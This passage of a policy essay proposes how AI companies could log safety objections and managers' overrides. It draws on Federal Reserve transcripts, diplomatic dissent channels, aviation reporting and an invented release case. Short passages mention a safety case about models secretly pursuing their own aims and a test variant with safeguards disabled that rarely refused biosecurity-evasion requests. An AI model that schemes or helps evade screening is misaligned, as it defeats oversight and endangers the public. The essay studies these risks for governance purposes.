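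The same message also puts her at risk. Her next manager can read it, and if the model works well, it will look as if she tried to delay a release for nothing. A lawyer for an injured customer could use it to argue that the company knew about the danger, which usually looks worse in court than not having noticed. A journalist or investor might draw the same conclusion. The release manager therefore has a reason to ask her to phone him next time instead of writing, and she has a reason to agree. If a company recorded every objection, employees might raise fewer of them and word them more blandly.

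Most evidence about which effect is larger comes from surveys and individual cases, which can't separate the effect of a record from the effects of everything else about a workplace. The closest thing to an experiment comes from the US central bank.

### Why employees keep quiet

In *Organizational silence*, Morrison and Milliken (2000) argued that employees in many organisations withhold information about problems, and that this is a collective pattern rather than individual timidity. Their paper proposes a theoretical model but does not test it. *Sounds of Silence*, NYU Stern's summary of their work, attributes the silence to employees' beliefs that they will suffer for speaking up and that it will make no difference. It cites a survey of 845 line managers in which only 29% of first-level supervisors thought their organisation encouraged people to express opinions openly.

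Milliken, Morrison and a colleague later interviewed 40 full-time employees from various industries, according to the Institute for Public Relations' *Employee Silence and Upward Communication*. About 85% of them (34 people) had at some point felt unable to raise a concern at work. The sample is small, and the figure doesn't measure what share of their concerns they withheld.

*Implicit Voice Theories* (Detert and Edmondson, 2011) reports four studies of what people assume about speaking up. Interviews at a large corporation suggested that employees held back even ideas that would have helped the company, and surveys then tested whether the same assumptions were common elsewhere. A blog summary, From the pages' *Implicit voice theories* (2012), lists five assumptions: the boss will take criticism of a project personally, employees need solid data or a solution before they speak, they shouldn't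 go over the boss's head, they shouldn't embarrass the boss, and speaking up will harm their careers. These beliefs helped explain who stayed silent, although a survey can't establish that they caused the silence.

A record could make several of these worries worse. A form that requires evidence and a proposed solution would put off people who think they need both before they speak. Sending a copy to the board bypasses the boss and may embarrass him. A ban on retaliation may not help, because people sometimes experience their reluctance as "a sense of inappropriateness" rather than intense fear, according to the study quoted in Ragan's *5 reasons employees keep their mouths shut*.

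### When the Federal Reserve published its transcripts

The Federal Open Market Committee sets US interest rates. Staff had taped its meetings since the 1970s, and members believed the tapes were erased afterwards. In October 1993 the chairman, Alan Greenspan, revealed that transcripts existed. The Federal Reserve soon agreed to publish them all, with a five-year delay for future meetings. Greenspan had warned Congress that publicity would reduce the record to "a sterile set of bland pronouncements".

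*Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC* (Hansen, McMahon and Prat, 2018) compared the four years before the change with the four years after it, for the 19 members serving at the time. In the part of the meeting where members debated policy, each member made 16% fewer statements on average and asked 29% fewer questions. They also spoke 30% more words and used 45% more numbers. Members seem to have argued less and read out more prepared remarks.

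Other changes could have contributed to those averages. For example, the Federal Reserve began lightly editing the transcripts, which may have removed short interjections. The researchers therefore also compared newcomers with veterans, since newcomers have more of a reputation to build and should react more strongly to publicity. The number of statements a newcomer made fell by an extra 34% of the earlier average, and the number of questions by an extra 52%, compared with a colleague who had 20 more years of experience in the Federal Reserve.

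The evidence that newcomers disagreed less is weaker. Their estimated probability of going along with Greenspan rose by only 3.5% relative to veterans, and the researchers inferred it from the topics members discussed. When they used a direct coding of who voiced dissent, the difference was not statistically significant. Meade and Stasavage (2004) found in *Publicity of debate and the incentive to dissent* that publication made members more reluctant to voice dissent, but they compared the committee before and after the change, so other events could have affected their result.

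Publication also had benefits. In the discussion of economic conditions, for which members prepare in advance, newcomers cited more data and covered a wider range of topics. Their topics also better predicted what Greenspan and the others would talk about later. Hansen and colleagues conclude that better preparation mattered at least as much as conformity. The same change would only partly help with safety objections, because well-prepared reports are valuable but so are unprepared questions such as "has anyone run this for more than one answer?"

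Some of the argument may have moved to unrecorded conversations. Swank, Swank and Visser (2006), in *Transparency and Pre-meetings*, model a committee of experts who want to look competent. Disagreement suggests that at least one of them is wrong, so if the public can read the transcript, members have a reason to settle the matter informally beforehand and then agree on the record. If some members miss the informal meeting, the decision can rest on less information than it would have in a closed meeting. The paper finds the committee's behaviour broadly consistent with the model.

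The voting figures also fit this explanation. According to Calomiris (2020), the governors, who work together in Washington, cast 208 of the 449 dissenting votes between 1957 and 2013, but only four of the 76 after 1993. The presidents of the regional banks, who have fewer chances to meet informally, cast the rest. But the public could already see the votes before 1993, so something other than the transcripts may have led the governors to dissent less.

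The transcripts also show that the official record of votes missed about three-quarters of the disagreement among members. *The FOMC*, an analysis of the internal discussions, found that members disagreed about the short-term interest rate roughly 30% of the time when they talked, while the dissent rate in the formal votes was 7.5%.

These are the best data on how people change what they say when they learn that others will read it. But the committee's members were senior officials with secure positions, and anyone could read what they had said. An evaluator who depends on her manager for a promotion might react more strongly, though she might react less if only an auditor can read the file.

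### The State Department's Dissent Channel

American diplomats have had a confidential way to object to policy since the early 1970s. The State Department's *Dissent Channel* (1998), a section of its staff manual, let any regular employee with US citizenship send a dissent to the top of the department. Supervisors could not block it, and the Policy Planning Staff had to pass it immediately to the secretary of state and a few other senior officials. The staff also had to acknowledge it within two working days and normally send a substantive reply within 30 to 60. The department could discipline anyone who retaliated or who revealed the author or the contents, and supervisors could not hold a dissent against its author in a performance review. Authors signed their messages, so senior officials knew who had objected.

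State Department employees rarely use the Dissent Channel. Berndt and Holzer, in *The State Department Dissent Channel*, count 404 messages in the department's retired files from 1972 to 2017, almost nine a year, with a peak of 33 in 1977. Low use doesn't prove that employees are afraid, because they are supposed to try ordinary channels first. When the number fell to five in 1983, many officers said they feared using the channel, according to the Alicia Patterson Foundation's *Dissent in the Foreign Service*. The director general of the Foreign Service suggested that the fall might be a sign of success. Project On Government Oversight's *Stifling Dissent* (2020), a review of dissent channels at six agencies, found many employees who feared retaliation or called the channels a waste of time, but some who had used them without reprisal.

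Outsiders can't easily tell whether the messages accomplish anything. The Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Department of State’s “Dissent Channel”* (2017) concluded from the few public messages that dissents may rarely affect policy. Berndt, a historian at the department, and Holzer, who helped to run the channel, write that dissents often feed into policy reviews. They have seen far more of the messages, but they also have an interest in the channel's reputation. Because the department keeps the messages secret to protect diplomats who dissent, it can't easily prove to sceptical diplomats that sending one is worthwhile, and some may decide not to.

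In July 2021, staff at the US embassy in Kabul used the channel to warn that the Afghan government might collapse quickly. Reportedly, 23 officials signed the cable. The Taliban took Kabul a month later. In March 2023, the House Foreign Affairs Committee, whose Republican majority was investigating the US withdrawal from Afghanistan, subpoenaed the cable and the department's reply.

The department resisted. Antony Blinken, the secretary of state, testified that its rules allowed only senior officials to see such cables, and that wider access could deter people from coming forward (quoted in The Washington Times, 2023). The president of the diplomats' union agreed, telling Government Executive (2023) that fear of disclosure might dissuade staff from offering their best advice. The committee's chairman, Michael McCaul, offered to read the documents privately with the signatories' names removed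 (McCaul, 2023). The department first provided a written summary and a classified briefing instead. In May it let McCaul and the committee's senior Democrat read the originals without the names, but maintained that these disclosures risked making staff less candid in future (State Department, 2023).

After reading the cable, McCaul wrote that the one-page summary had failed to convey the urgency of the warning. In a letter published in the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *McCaul Presses State Department to Give All Committee Members Access*, he also argued that if diplomats stopped speaking frankly, it would be because the administration had ignored them in 2021, not because Congress wanted to know what they had said. Three ambassadors supported him, including Thomas Boyatt, who had dissented over Cyprus in the 1970s. Reuters' *Under Threat of Contempt, Biden Admin Lets Republicans See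 Document* (2023) reports that the department agreed in June to let all 51 committee members see the cable and the reply, and that McCaul dropped his threat of contempt proceedings.

Both sides were predicting how diplomats would react, and the number of later messages would be weak evidence of who was right. If messages arrived independently at an average of nine a year, a year with four or fewer would occur by chance about once in 18 years, so only a very large or lasting drop would be convincing. But the compromise shows that a reader can do without the names. McCaul accepted the redactions and still learned more from the original wording than from the summary. Removing names hides 23 signatories more easily than a single one, whose expertise or writing style may identify her.

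### Reports that regulators and courts can't use

Aviation offers people stronger protection in return for reporting mistakes. In October 1974, a United Airlines crew approaching Washington's Dulles airport misunderstood their clearance and narrowly missed a hill. United warned its own pilots, but nobody warned other airlines, and six weeks later a TWA flight hit the same hill, killing 92 people. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) then set up a national reporting scheme. It asked NASA to collect the reports because pilots were unlikely to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences.

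Under the Aviation Safety Reporting System, pilots, air traffic controllers and others send NASA a report with their name on a detachable strip. NASA's analysts can call them with questions, then return the strip and remove identifying details before sharing the report. The FAA doesn't use the reports to punish anyone, unless they concern accidents or crimes. It can still record a violation it learns of in another way, but it waives the penalty if the person reported it to NASA within ten days, didn't break the rule deliberately, and has had no violation in the previous five years.

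The system has collected more than two million reports, probably far more than the FAA would have received on its own. In return, the FAA gives up some penalties, and investigators can't go back to a reporter once NASA has returned the strip. The reports also can't be used to measure how common a problem is, since people have an extra reason to file when they fear they have broken a rule. The scheme fits AI companies imperfectly because pilots mostly report their own mistakes to an outside body, whereas the evaluator is criticising her manager's plan. Immunity from a regulator would do little for her, but she might value a recipient outside the company who could call her back.

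Under the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005, US hospitals can send error reports to a registered patient safety organisation, and courts generally can't make them hand those reports over to a patient who sues. The act doesn't cover the patient's medical record, or information that a hospital collects separately for another purpose. The Florida Supreme Court decided in 2017 that hospitals couldn't use the act to withhold incident reports that state law required them to keep. A nurse who writes a report therefore can't be certain who will read it.

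Legal protection also hasn't made staff report everything. Hospitals were still missing about half of the injuries to Medicare patients years after the act passed, and a legal privilege can't help when staff don't recognise an event as harm.

### Writing for a future lawsuit

Most companies have no such privilege for safety concerns, so some teach their staff to write cautiously. The best-documented case is General Motors, which for years failed to recall cars with a faulty ignition switch. The switch could turn off the engine and disable the airbags while someone was driving, and a compensation fund later accepted claims for 124 deaths. In 2014 the US road safety regulator published a GM training presentation from 2008 with a list of words for employees to avoid. Some were exaggerations, such as "rolling sarcophagus", but the list also included "defect" and "safety". The presentation suggested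 that staff write "does not perform to design" instead of "defect", and "issue" or "condition" instead of "problem".

GM's reason was understandable. An engineer who calls a part a deathtrap in an angry email may be wrong, and a jury will still remember the phrase. But the advice makes a serious warning harder to distinguish from a trivial one. At Partners HealthCare, the angriest comments were a better guide to faulty alerts than the most numerous ones, and GM's list would have removed that signal. An investigation that GM commissioned also found that some employees took no notes at safety meetings because they believed the company's lawyers didn't want any. No one can show that plainer language would have led to an earlier recall, since GM had many other failures, including engineers who didn't understand how the switch affected the airbags.

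Another response is to send concerns through lawyers. In the United States, attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications made to get legal advice, but it doesn't protect the underlying facts. If the evaluator asks the company's lawyer whether short tests break the law, her question may be privileged, but a court can still ask her how long the tests were. Copying a lawyer into an ordinary email doesn't make it privileged. In 2022 the US Justice Department accused Google of training employees to add lawyers to sensitive emails and ask for advice they didn't need, so that the company could withhold the emails from investigators. Google denied wrongdoing, and the judge declined to punish it for the practice. Sending safety objections through lawyers may also leave them in a legal file where the engineers who could fix the problem never see them.

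### What AI companies let their staff say

In May 2024, Vox reported that departing OpenAI employees had to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage the company or risk losing shares they had already earned. The agreement also barred them from revealing that it existed. Sam Altman apologised and said OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested shares. The company then released former employees from the promise, except where the agreement bound both sides.

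Eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind published an open letter the following month, saying that confidentiality agreements prevented them from voicing their concerns. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* pointed out that they gave few details. The agreements made the letter harder to judge, because people bound by them and people with little to reveal would both be expected to give few details. Anthropic acknowledged in July 2024 that some of its severance agreements had contained non-disparagement clauses. In its October 2024 safety policy, it promised not to use such terms in a way that would discourage people from raising safety concerns in public.

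These clauses mattered most to people who had left. Internal rules matter more to current staff, who can compare them between companies only if they are published. When the Future of Life Institute (2025) surveyed AI companies about their whistleblowing policies, OpenAI linked to a public one, while xAI and Anthropic said theirs were not public. OpenAI's (2026) policy, revised this January, covers concerns about AI safety as well as about laws and company rules.

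AIWI's review of whistleblower cases found that most whistleblowers had first raised the issue internally, and usually went outside only after that failed. The sample can't show how often internal reports succeed, because people whose employers fix the problem seldom become whistleblowers. But it suggests that a company that fails to answer an objection may cause the leak it fears. None of these sources surveyed a broad sample of AI company staff on whether they feel safe objecting. The nuclear regulator has asked its own employees such questions for decades, so an AI company could do the same.

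### Named, confidential and anonymous objections

A *confidential* objection comes from somebody whose name the recipient knows but keeps from others, while nobody knows who wrote an *anonymous* one.

| | Candour | Follow-up | Later accountability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named | Lowest if the objector depends on the people she is criticising | Easy, because anyone can ask her questions | She can prove she spoke, and readers can judge her expertise |
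| Confidential | Higher if she trusts the recipient | The recipient can question her and pass on the reply | She can still prove she spoke, if the recipient keeps the record |
| Anonymous | Potentially the highest | Difficult unless the system allows messages both ways | She can't easily prove it was her, but readers can still ask who decided |

The candour column is the least certain. The Federal Reserve studies support the view that people speak more guardedly when outsiders can read what they said with their names attached, but nobody has run a similar test comparing confidential and anonymous objections at a company. The other two columns follow mostly from how the arrangements work.

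Anonymity also weakens the evidence in a file. Five anonymous messages about short tests could come from five evaluators who reached the same conclusion separately or from one evaluator who wrote five times, and a reader can't tell which. If objectors instead give their names to one person who keeps them confidential, that person can tell. But objectors have to trust that person, so an executive who wants the model released quickly is a poor choice.

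In a small team, the differences among the three may disappear. If only one evaluator at the company has ever asked how the model behaves after several hours of work, the release manager will know who wrote the message even if it is unsigned.

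## How should an AI company design its objection and override record?

In the invented case, the evaluator's warning stayed in a message and the release manager never wrote down his real reason for overriding it. A useful record puts the warning and the reason side by side, and is quick enough to complete that neither person avoids it.

### Which objections get a full record

Every safety objection gets a short entry with the date, the planned action, a sentence or two from the objector, and a link to their message. An entry takes a couple of minutes to write and can be vague, so the testers who thought the GPT-4o update felt slightly off could have filed one.

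The company opens a *full record* if the objector asks for one, if a safety committee or outside tester advises against the action, or if someone else has filed an entry about the same problem in the past six months. It applies these rules before anyone decides what to do. If it waited until a manager had overridden someone, it would have no comparable records of upheld objections, and a manager could avoid a full record by calling the objection "feedback".

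Some objections should come from people whose job is to raise them. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) proposes three rounds of challenge to a safety case. The team that wrote the case, then colleagues who weren't involved, and then outsiders look for flaws, and the team revises the case after each round. Someone appointed to challenge the case risks less by objecting than an evaluator who objects without being asked, but may know less about the model.

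### A full record and a rote one

The table shows two invented records of the same release. The names and figures are also invented.

| Field | Full record | Rote record |
|---|---|---|
| Planned action | Release model K on Thursday 4 March with access to customers' files | Release model K |
| Objection | Ruth Pell, evaluator, Tuesday 2 March: "All our tests are one question, one answer. Customers will leave this running in their files for hours. Nobody here knows what it does in hour three." | Evaluator suggested further testing |
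| Type of claim | The evidence is inadequate; Pell doesn't claim the model is dangerous | – |
| Evidence | A list of the 41 tests; usage data from trial customers, half of whose sessions lasted over two hours | – |
| Forecast if nothing changes | "One in five that a customer loses files within 60 days, in a session of more than an hour. Support will hear about it before our monitoring does." | – |
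| Strongest point, chosen by Pell | No test resembles the way customers will use the model | – |
| Reply | Dan Kovac, release manager, Wednesday 3 March: "She's right, and I have no evidence that long sessions are safe. Long tests would take until 15 March, and two contracts start on Friday. We can restore deleted files for 30 days, so I accept the risk in short sessions but not in long ones." | Risk acceptable given existing mitigations |
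| Decision | Partly upheld, with sessions limited to one hour; otherwise overridden | Approved |
| Conditions | Alert for unrequested deletions live at release; long tests finished by 15 March. If the team misses either, file access goes off until Kovac signs a new decision | Monitor after launch |
| Reopen if | A customer permanently loses a file | – |
| Pell's correction | "This only covers deletion. I'm also worried about it sending files somewhere, and a backup won't fix that." Kovac blocked outgoing transfers the same day | – |
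| Review on 3 May | Tests finished on 17 March, so file access was off for two days. They found two faults, and the one-hour limit stayed. One customer lost files in a 50-minute session and recovered them | Resolved |

Every entry in the rote record could be true, but a reader in May could not learn from it what Pell feared, why Kovac went ahead or whether anyone ran the tests.

The "type of claim" field protects objections like Pell's. *LLMs as Judges* (2025), a paper on automated review of safety cases, distinguishes a rebuttal, which is a supported counter-argument, from an undercutting challenge, which adds facts that weaken an argument. Pell's objection is an undercutting challenge. If the company only let her describe the harm the model would do, she would have to prove a danger nobody had tested for, as Thiokol's engineers were asked to do before the Challenger launch.

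Her forecast gives later readers something to compare with events, but the company can learn about her judgement only from many forecasts, since a one-in-five forecast isn't wrong just because the event didn't happen. This one can't be scored, because Kovac's time limit ruled out the sessions she was worried about. The company should keep forecasts out of performance reviews, or cautious people will leave the field blank.

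Pell chooses the strongest point so that Kovac can't answer a weaker one. Kovac can respond with evidence, change the plan or openly accept the risk. He also has to mention his deadline if it influenced him, as Michael Griffin did when he approved the shuttle launch in 2006. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) includes a safety case with a table of known doubts. One of them, that an AI system might act faster than its overseers can respond, is rated high severity and marked "Acknowledged, unresolved". According to the paper, listing an open doubt is not evidence that the case will fail. A manager who can mark an objection as unresolved doesn't have to pretend he has settled it.

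The "reopen if" field follows a suggestion in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026). Google DeepMind had argued that one of its models lacked the ability to cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own aims. The reviewers wanted the case to specify what observed behaviour would invalidate it, partly because developers were working to improve some of the abilities it assumed were weak. They also couldn't tell whether DeepMind had used the case in deciding to deploy the model, which is why the first field names a particular action.

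Several other fields in the record resemble those in the *Defeater Cards* template (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026). A *defeater* is a reason to doubt a claim in a safety case. The researchers used 46 papers to derive 16 criteria for documenting one, including the reason for dismissing it, the residual risk and the events that should prompt another look. They recommend keeping rejected arguments, which can be as informative as accepted ones. They also complain that many published defeaters amount to "Unless it doesn't work", and their template prompts people to explain how the failure would happen. That is reasonable for a full record, but people who can't yet explain the failure should still be able to file a short entry. The researchers have tried the template on two example systems but have not yet studied how people use it.

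The record should use the same fields for upheld objections as for overridden ones. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (November 2026) contains the material for such an entry. It describes an early variant of the OpenAI model that had one layer of biological safeguards switched off and rarely refused requests in a test about evading screening. SecureBio, an outside tester, delivered preliminary findings on 30 October and received updated versions of the model on 6 November. OpenAI provided a variant that refused every request in the test, and released the model publicly on 17 November. Variants with the full production safeguards had refused throughout, so the change strengthened a second line of defence. Without the report, outsiders would have seen that the model refused these requests, but not that an earlier variant rarely did.

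### Copies and access

As soon as Pell files her objection, the system sends a copy to someone who doesn't report to Kovac or his superiors. The obvious recipient is an internal auditor. In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, Schuett (2023) argues that AI companies should have auditors who report to the board, but warns that senior management can capture them. Having the board appoint the head of audit and set her pay would reduce that risk.

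The company could also send an outside reviewer a cryptographic fingerprint of each record, a short code that changes if anyone alters the text. The reviewer could later check that nobody had rewritten the record, without having held any secrets in the meantime. This would help because even Anthropic's public risk reports still rely largely on self-reporting, as GovAI points out. Anthropic's criteria for external reviewers would suit this role, since they exclude organisations with a financial interest in Anthropic and those whose success depends entirely on working with companies like it.

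Different readers need different parts of the record:

| Reader | What they can read | When |
|---|---|---|
| Staff working on the model | The full record, without the objector's name if she asked for confidentiality | At once |
| Other staff | The issue, the decision, the reply and the decider's name | After the decision |
| Internal auditor | Everything, including confidential names | At once |
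| Board | Any record on request; overrides of the safety committee automatically | Within a day of the decision |
| Regulator | The full record, without the objector's name unless she agrees or the law requires it | On request |
| Public | Yearly totals of upheld and overridden objections and of met and missed conditions | Once a year |

Technical details that could help an attacker belong in a separate appendix, because someone who only has to check whether Kovac replied doesn't need to know how to misuse the model. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, suggest dividing access in a similar way. General auditors would read policies and governance documents on ordinary company systems, while technical evaluators would examine model weights and adversarial test logs in a "clean room" from which they can't export data.

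The company keeps each record, along with the linked messages and test results, for ten years after it withdraws the model. Otherwise, it might delete the conversations surrounding an incident under its standard retention rules before anyone investigates, as the company did in one of the sample audit findings in the paper by Gomez and colleagues.

### The evidence for each feature

In the next table, "Trial" means that a randomised trial tested something similar. "Cases" means that documented cases show the problem the feature is meant to solve, but only sometimes show that the feature solves it.

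| Feature | Support | Nearest evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Written reply that colleagues can read | Trial | Visible justifications reduced unnecessary antibiotic prescriptions |
| Few full records | Cases | Doctors who saw constant alerts entered rote reasons |
| Objector's own words | Cases | Summaries omitted or weakened the Challenger and Kabul warnings |
| Type of claim | Cases | Thiokol's engineers had to prove that the boosters would fail |
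| Forecast | Reasoning | None |
| Objector's right to correct | Reasoning | Cases show misleading summaries but not a correction that worked |
| Conditions and review date | Cases | Doctors ordered about a third of the tests they had promised in time |
| Equal recording of upheld objections | Reasoning | The arithmetic of selection bias |
| Copy outside the line of command | Cases | NASA's launch officials never heard the engineers' objection |
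| Long retention | Reasoning | None |
| Levels of access | Cases | Congress learned from the Kabul cable without seeing names |

Even the trial is indirect evidence, because the doctors were justifying their own prescriptions rather than answering a colleague.

### A year of records

Records give early warning only if someone reads them together. At the invented company, a safety manager reads new entries every week and groups those about the same problem. The internal auditor reviews the whole file each quarter and reports to a committee of the board. After ten releases, the auditor's figures for the year look like this:

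| | Jan–Mar | Apr–Jun | Jul–Sep | Oct–Dec |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full records | 7 | 9 | 8 | 2 |
| Upheld in full | 3 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Overridden at least in part | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Independent objections about long sessions | 1 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Conditions due | 4 | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| Conditions met on time | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Objections in messages about one sampled release | 3 | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| Of those, already in the log | 3 | 4 | 3 | 1 |

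Under a rule the company set in January, when two people independently object to the same problem within six months, the head of the responsible team has 15 working days to change the practice or explain to the board committee why not. In April an evaluator who had never spoken to Pell objected that another model had not been tested in long sessions. Each release manager had treated the gap as a one-off and handled it by imposing a condition. The rule now required the head of evaluations to address the general problem, and the head made long sessions part of the standard tests. The only objection in the third quarter concerned a model that the team had tested before the change.

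When teams meet fewer than three-quarters of their conditions on time, managers need the committee's consent to release a model on the promise of later work. Teams met two out of five in the second quarter, so this rule applied for the next three months. The auditor doesn't accept a ticked box as proof that a team has met a condition. Gomez and colleagues cite the 2017 data breach at the credit bureau Equifax, which had documented risk registers and procedures but left known vulnerabilities unpatched. If a condition requires monitoring, the auditor triggers a harmless test case and checks whether anyone notices.

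The fourth quarter, which looks like the best of the year, had so few full records that chance is an unlikely explanation. At the earlier average of eight a quarter, two or fewer would occur by chance only about once in 70 quarters. The log was also missing four of the five objections the auditor found in messages about one release. Under a third rule, when the log is missing more than a quarter of the objections in such a sample, the auditor interviews the objectors and reports to the board committee without going through the objectors' managers. From the interviews, she learned that a new release manager had been asking people to phone him first.

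This kind of review goes further than the published proposals. Gomez and colleagues suggest that auditors use board and risk committee minutes to check whether any deployment went ahead despite documented, unresolved safety concerns or dissent. That is a good test, but it would miss Pell's objection, which never reached a committee. They also suggest looking for cases where the company's safety framework halted or changed a decision. Those cases are much easier to find if the company records upheld objections.

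### Defensive replies, floods, delays and phone calls

Decision-makers who expect a lawyer to read their replies will write defensively. The company can't prevent this, but it can have the auditor return empty replies, meaning any that a manager could paste unchanged into the record of another release. The auditor would return "Risk acceptable given existing mitigations" but accept a reply that mentions 30 days of backups. The board should also judge managers by what they knew and whether they kept their promises, because a manager who expects blame for every bad outcome will write as little as possible. A company lawyer could still fairly object that Kovac's line about two contracts would sound terrible in court, but without such a record the company might be unable to explain the release at all, like the nuclear regulator after Davis-Besse.

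Staff at the US nuclear regulator file few formal objections, which suggests that silence is a likelier problem than a flood of objections. If somebody files 40 objections to one release, the safety manager can group them and ask for one reply to the strongest. Gaming by people defending the release may be harder to detect. Gohar and colleagues warn of "defeater hacking", in which people document many minor doubts and leave out the serious ones to make a case look thoroughly tested. The auditor's sample of messages partly guards against this.

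The 26 full records in the invented year would take 78 hours of work if each took three hours in total. That is a small amount of work, but a delay just before a release may be a serious problem. Kovac therefore has to answer only the strongest point before he releases the model, and can complete the rest within five working days. If waiting would itself be dangerous, as with an urgent security fix, he can act first and write his reply within a day. The near-total block on one drug combination had no such exception and delayed urgent treatment.

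Deeper reviews can't fit into this timetable. Six people spent about four person-months reviewing DeepMind's safety case. They found a substantial weakness in the safety case's premise that a misaligned AI system would need the stealth of the most skilled humans to cause severe harm. Severe harm doesn't always require stealth. In 2024, for instance, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million computers without anyone hiding anything. A release manager can't wait three months for a finding like that, but the company can commission such reviews of arguments it reuses across models.

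Informal talk will replace some writing, and often it should. In *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), experienced AI safety researchers scored research proposals separately, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Estimated agreement rose from 53% to 68%, although the higher figure includes only judgements the researchers were highly confident in. Some had disagreed about whether a technique would work, while others had misread the proposal. Pell and Kovac should therefore talk before he replies, and nobody needs to record the conversation. If it satisfies her, she writes a sentence explaining what changed her mind; otherwise, her original message stands.

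### Would a veto do more?

A record doesn't stop a dangerous release, because an executive who is determined to launch can write an honest reply, accept the risk and go ahead. The Future of Life Institute recommends that OpenAI's leadership no longer be able to override the Safety Advisory Group. The group would then not have to persuade an executive who has a commercial interest in the launch.

Giving a safety chief a veto also affects who gets the job. Executives who can ignore the safety chief may be willing to appoint someone independent and very cautious. If that person could block a launch, the executives would have a reason to choose someone more agreeable. A company deciding whether to grant a veto may therefore be choosing between a perceptive critic who has to persuade and a milder one who can veto but rarely sees a reason to.

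The shuttle cases suggest two further problems. Thiokol had something close to a veto over Challenger, because a NASA manager wouldn't launch against its advice, and the pressure then fell on the executive who could use it. The two officials who voted "no-go" on Discovery were willing to let it fly. If their votes had automatically stopped the launch, they might have voted "go", and NASA would have lost a clear statement of their concern.

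These arguments count against some vetoes more than others. The effect on appointments is much weaker if executives neither choose the veto holder nor decide whether to renew the appointment. OpenAI's leadership currently appoints the advisory group's members for one-year terms, so a veto for that group would be weaker than it sounds. The best arrangement is probably a veto limited to catastrophic risks and held by people whom the board appoints for long, fixed terms. Such decisions are rare enough that an unnecessary delay is worth accepting. For everything else, a veto would block too many harmless releases. The objector could instead have the right to a short pause, perhaps three working days, while someone above the release manager reads the record. No trial or case cited here tests either arrangement.

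A company that lets someone veto releases would still need these records, because a veto-holder who allows a disputed release has also overridden an objection and should have to explain why.

### AI tools for handling objections

Language models can already help with clerical work such as grouping entries on the same subject, reminding teams of overdue conditions and searching messages for objections that nobody logged. A model could also help Pell turn a rough worry into a full record, as long as the company keeps her first message. The model's version might add evidence she doesn't have, or remove the kind of irritation that made doctors' comments a good guide to faulty alerts. Kovac could also use the same tool to write a fluent reply without thinking about the objection.

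Drafting tools could also increase the number of objections. *Automating Quality Assessment with NLP of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (2026) uses 171 AI-written objections to just two industrial safety cases, one for a car's cruise control and one for the system that protects the Large Hadron Collider. People had reviewed these objections by hand, and the paper aims to automate that review.

Companies should be much more careful about letting a model decide which objections deserve an answer. Baig and colleagues tested whether models could pick which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers had judged better. On 92 pairs, the best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers. Guessing would give 50%, and almost all the models scored within two standard deviations of that. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol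 scored near chance, although they were among the strongest models on general tests of AI agents.

Deciding whether an objection should delay a release takes judgement similar to the kind the benchmark tests, so there is little reason to expect models to do it well. These results don't settle the question, because the benchmark measures agreement with experts, who may be wrong, and each model's score is uncertain by about ten percentage points. A reader of a post about *TASTE* also objected that neither the people nor the models had the resources to form a considered opinion.

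A model's suggestion is easier to trust when an experiment can test it. Pell might therefore get more help by asking a model to design a quick test of long sessions than by asking it whether her worry justifies a delay. The company should not use model K, or a closely related model, to sort objections to model K's release, because a fault in the model could affect how it handles complaints about that fault.

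### A trial of two formats

A company could test much of this design on itself. It would randomly assign half of its product teams to the full record and half to a simpler form, with one box for the objection and one for the reason. Assigning whole teams would prevent a manager from using both formats and carrying habits between them. All teams would use the same rules about which objections qualify.

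After a year, outside reviewers would read each objection and its reply as plain text, without knowing which format was used or what happened after the release. They would judge whether the reply answered the objection and contained a checkable claim. The auditor would compare the groups on how many conditions they met and how many of the objections found in a sample of messages had reached the log. An anonymous survey before and after the trial would ask staff whether they had kept a safety concern to themselves. If the full format produced better replies but led more staff to keep concerns to themselves, the company should not adopt it unchanged.

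Suppose 40% of replies on the simple form contain a checkable claim, and 75% on the full one. With 30 objections in each group, the company would have about an 80% chance of detecting the difference, or less if replies from the same team resemble one another. At 26 full records a year, one company would need more than two years to collect 60 records. Several companies could run the trial together and share only the reviewers' scores.

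Even a joint trial would be far too small to show whether better records prevent harm. If the full format cut the rate of harm after an override from 2% to 1%, the companies would need about 2,300 overrides in each group to have the same chance of detecting the drop.
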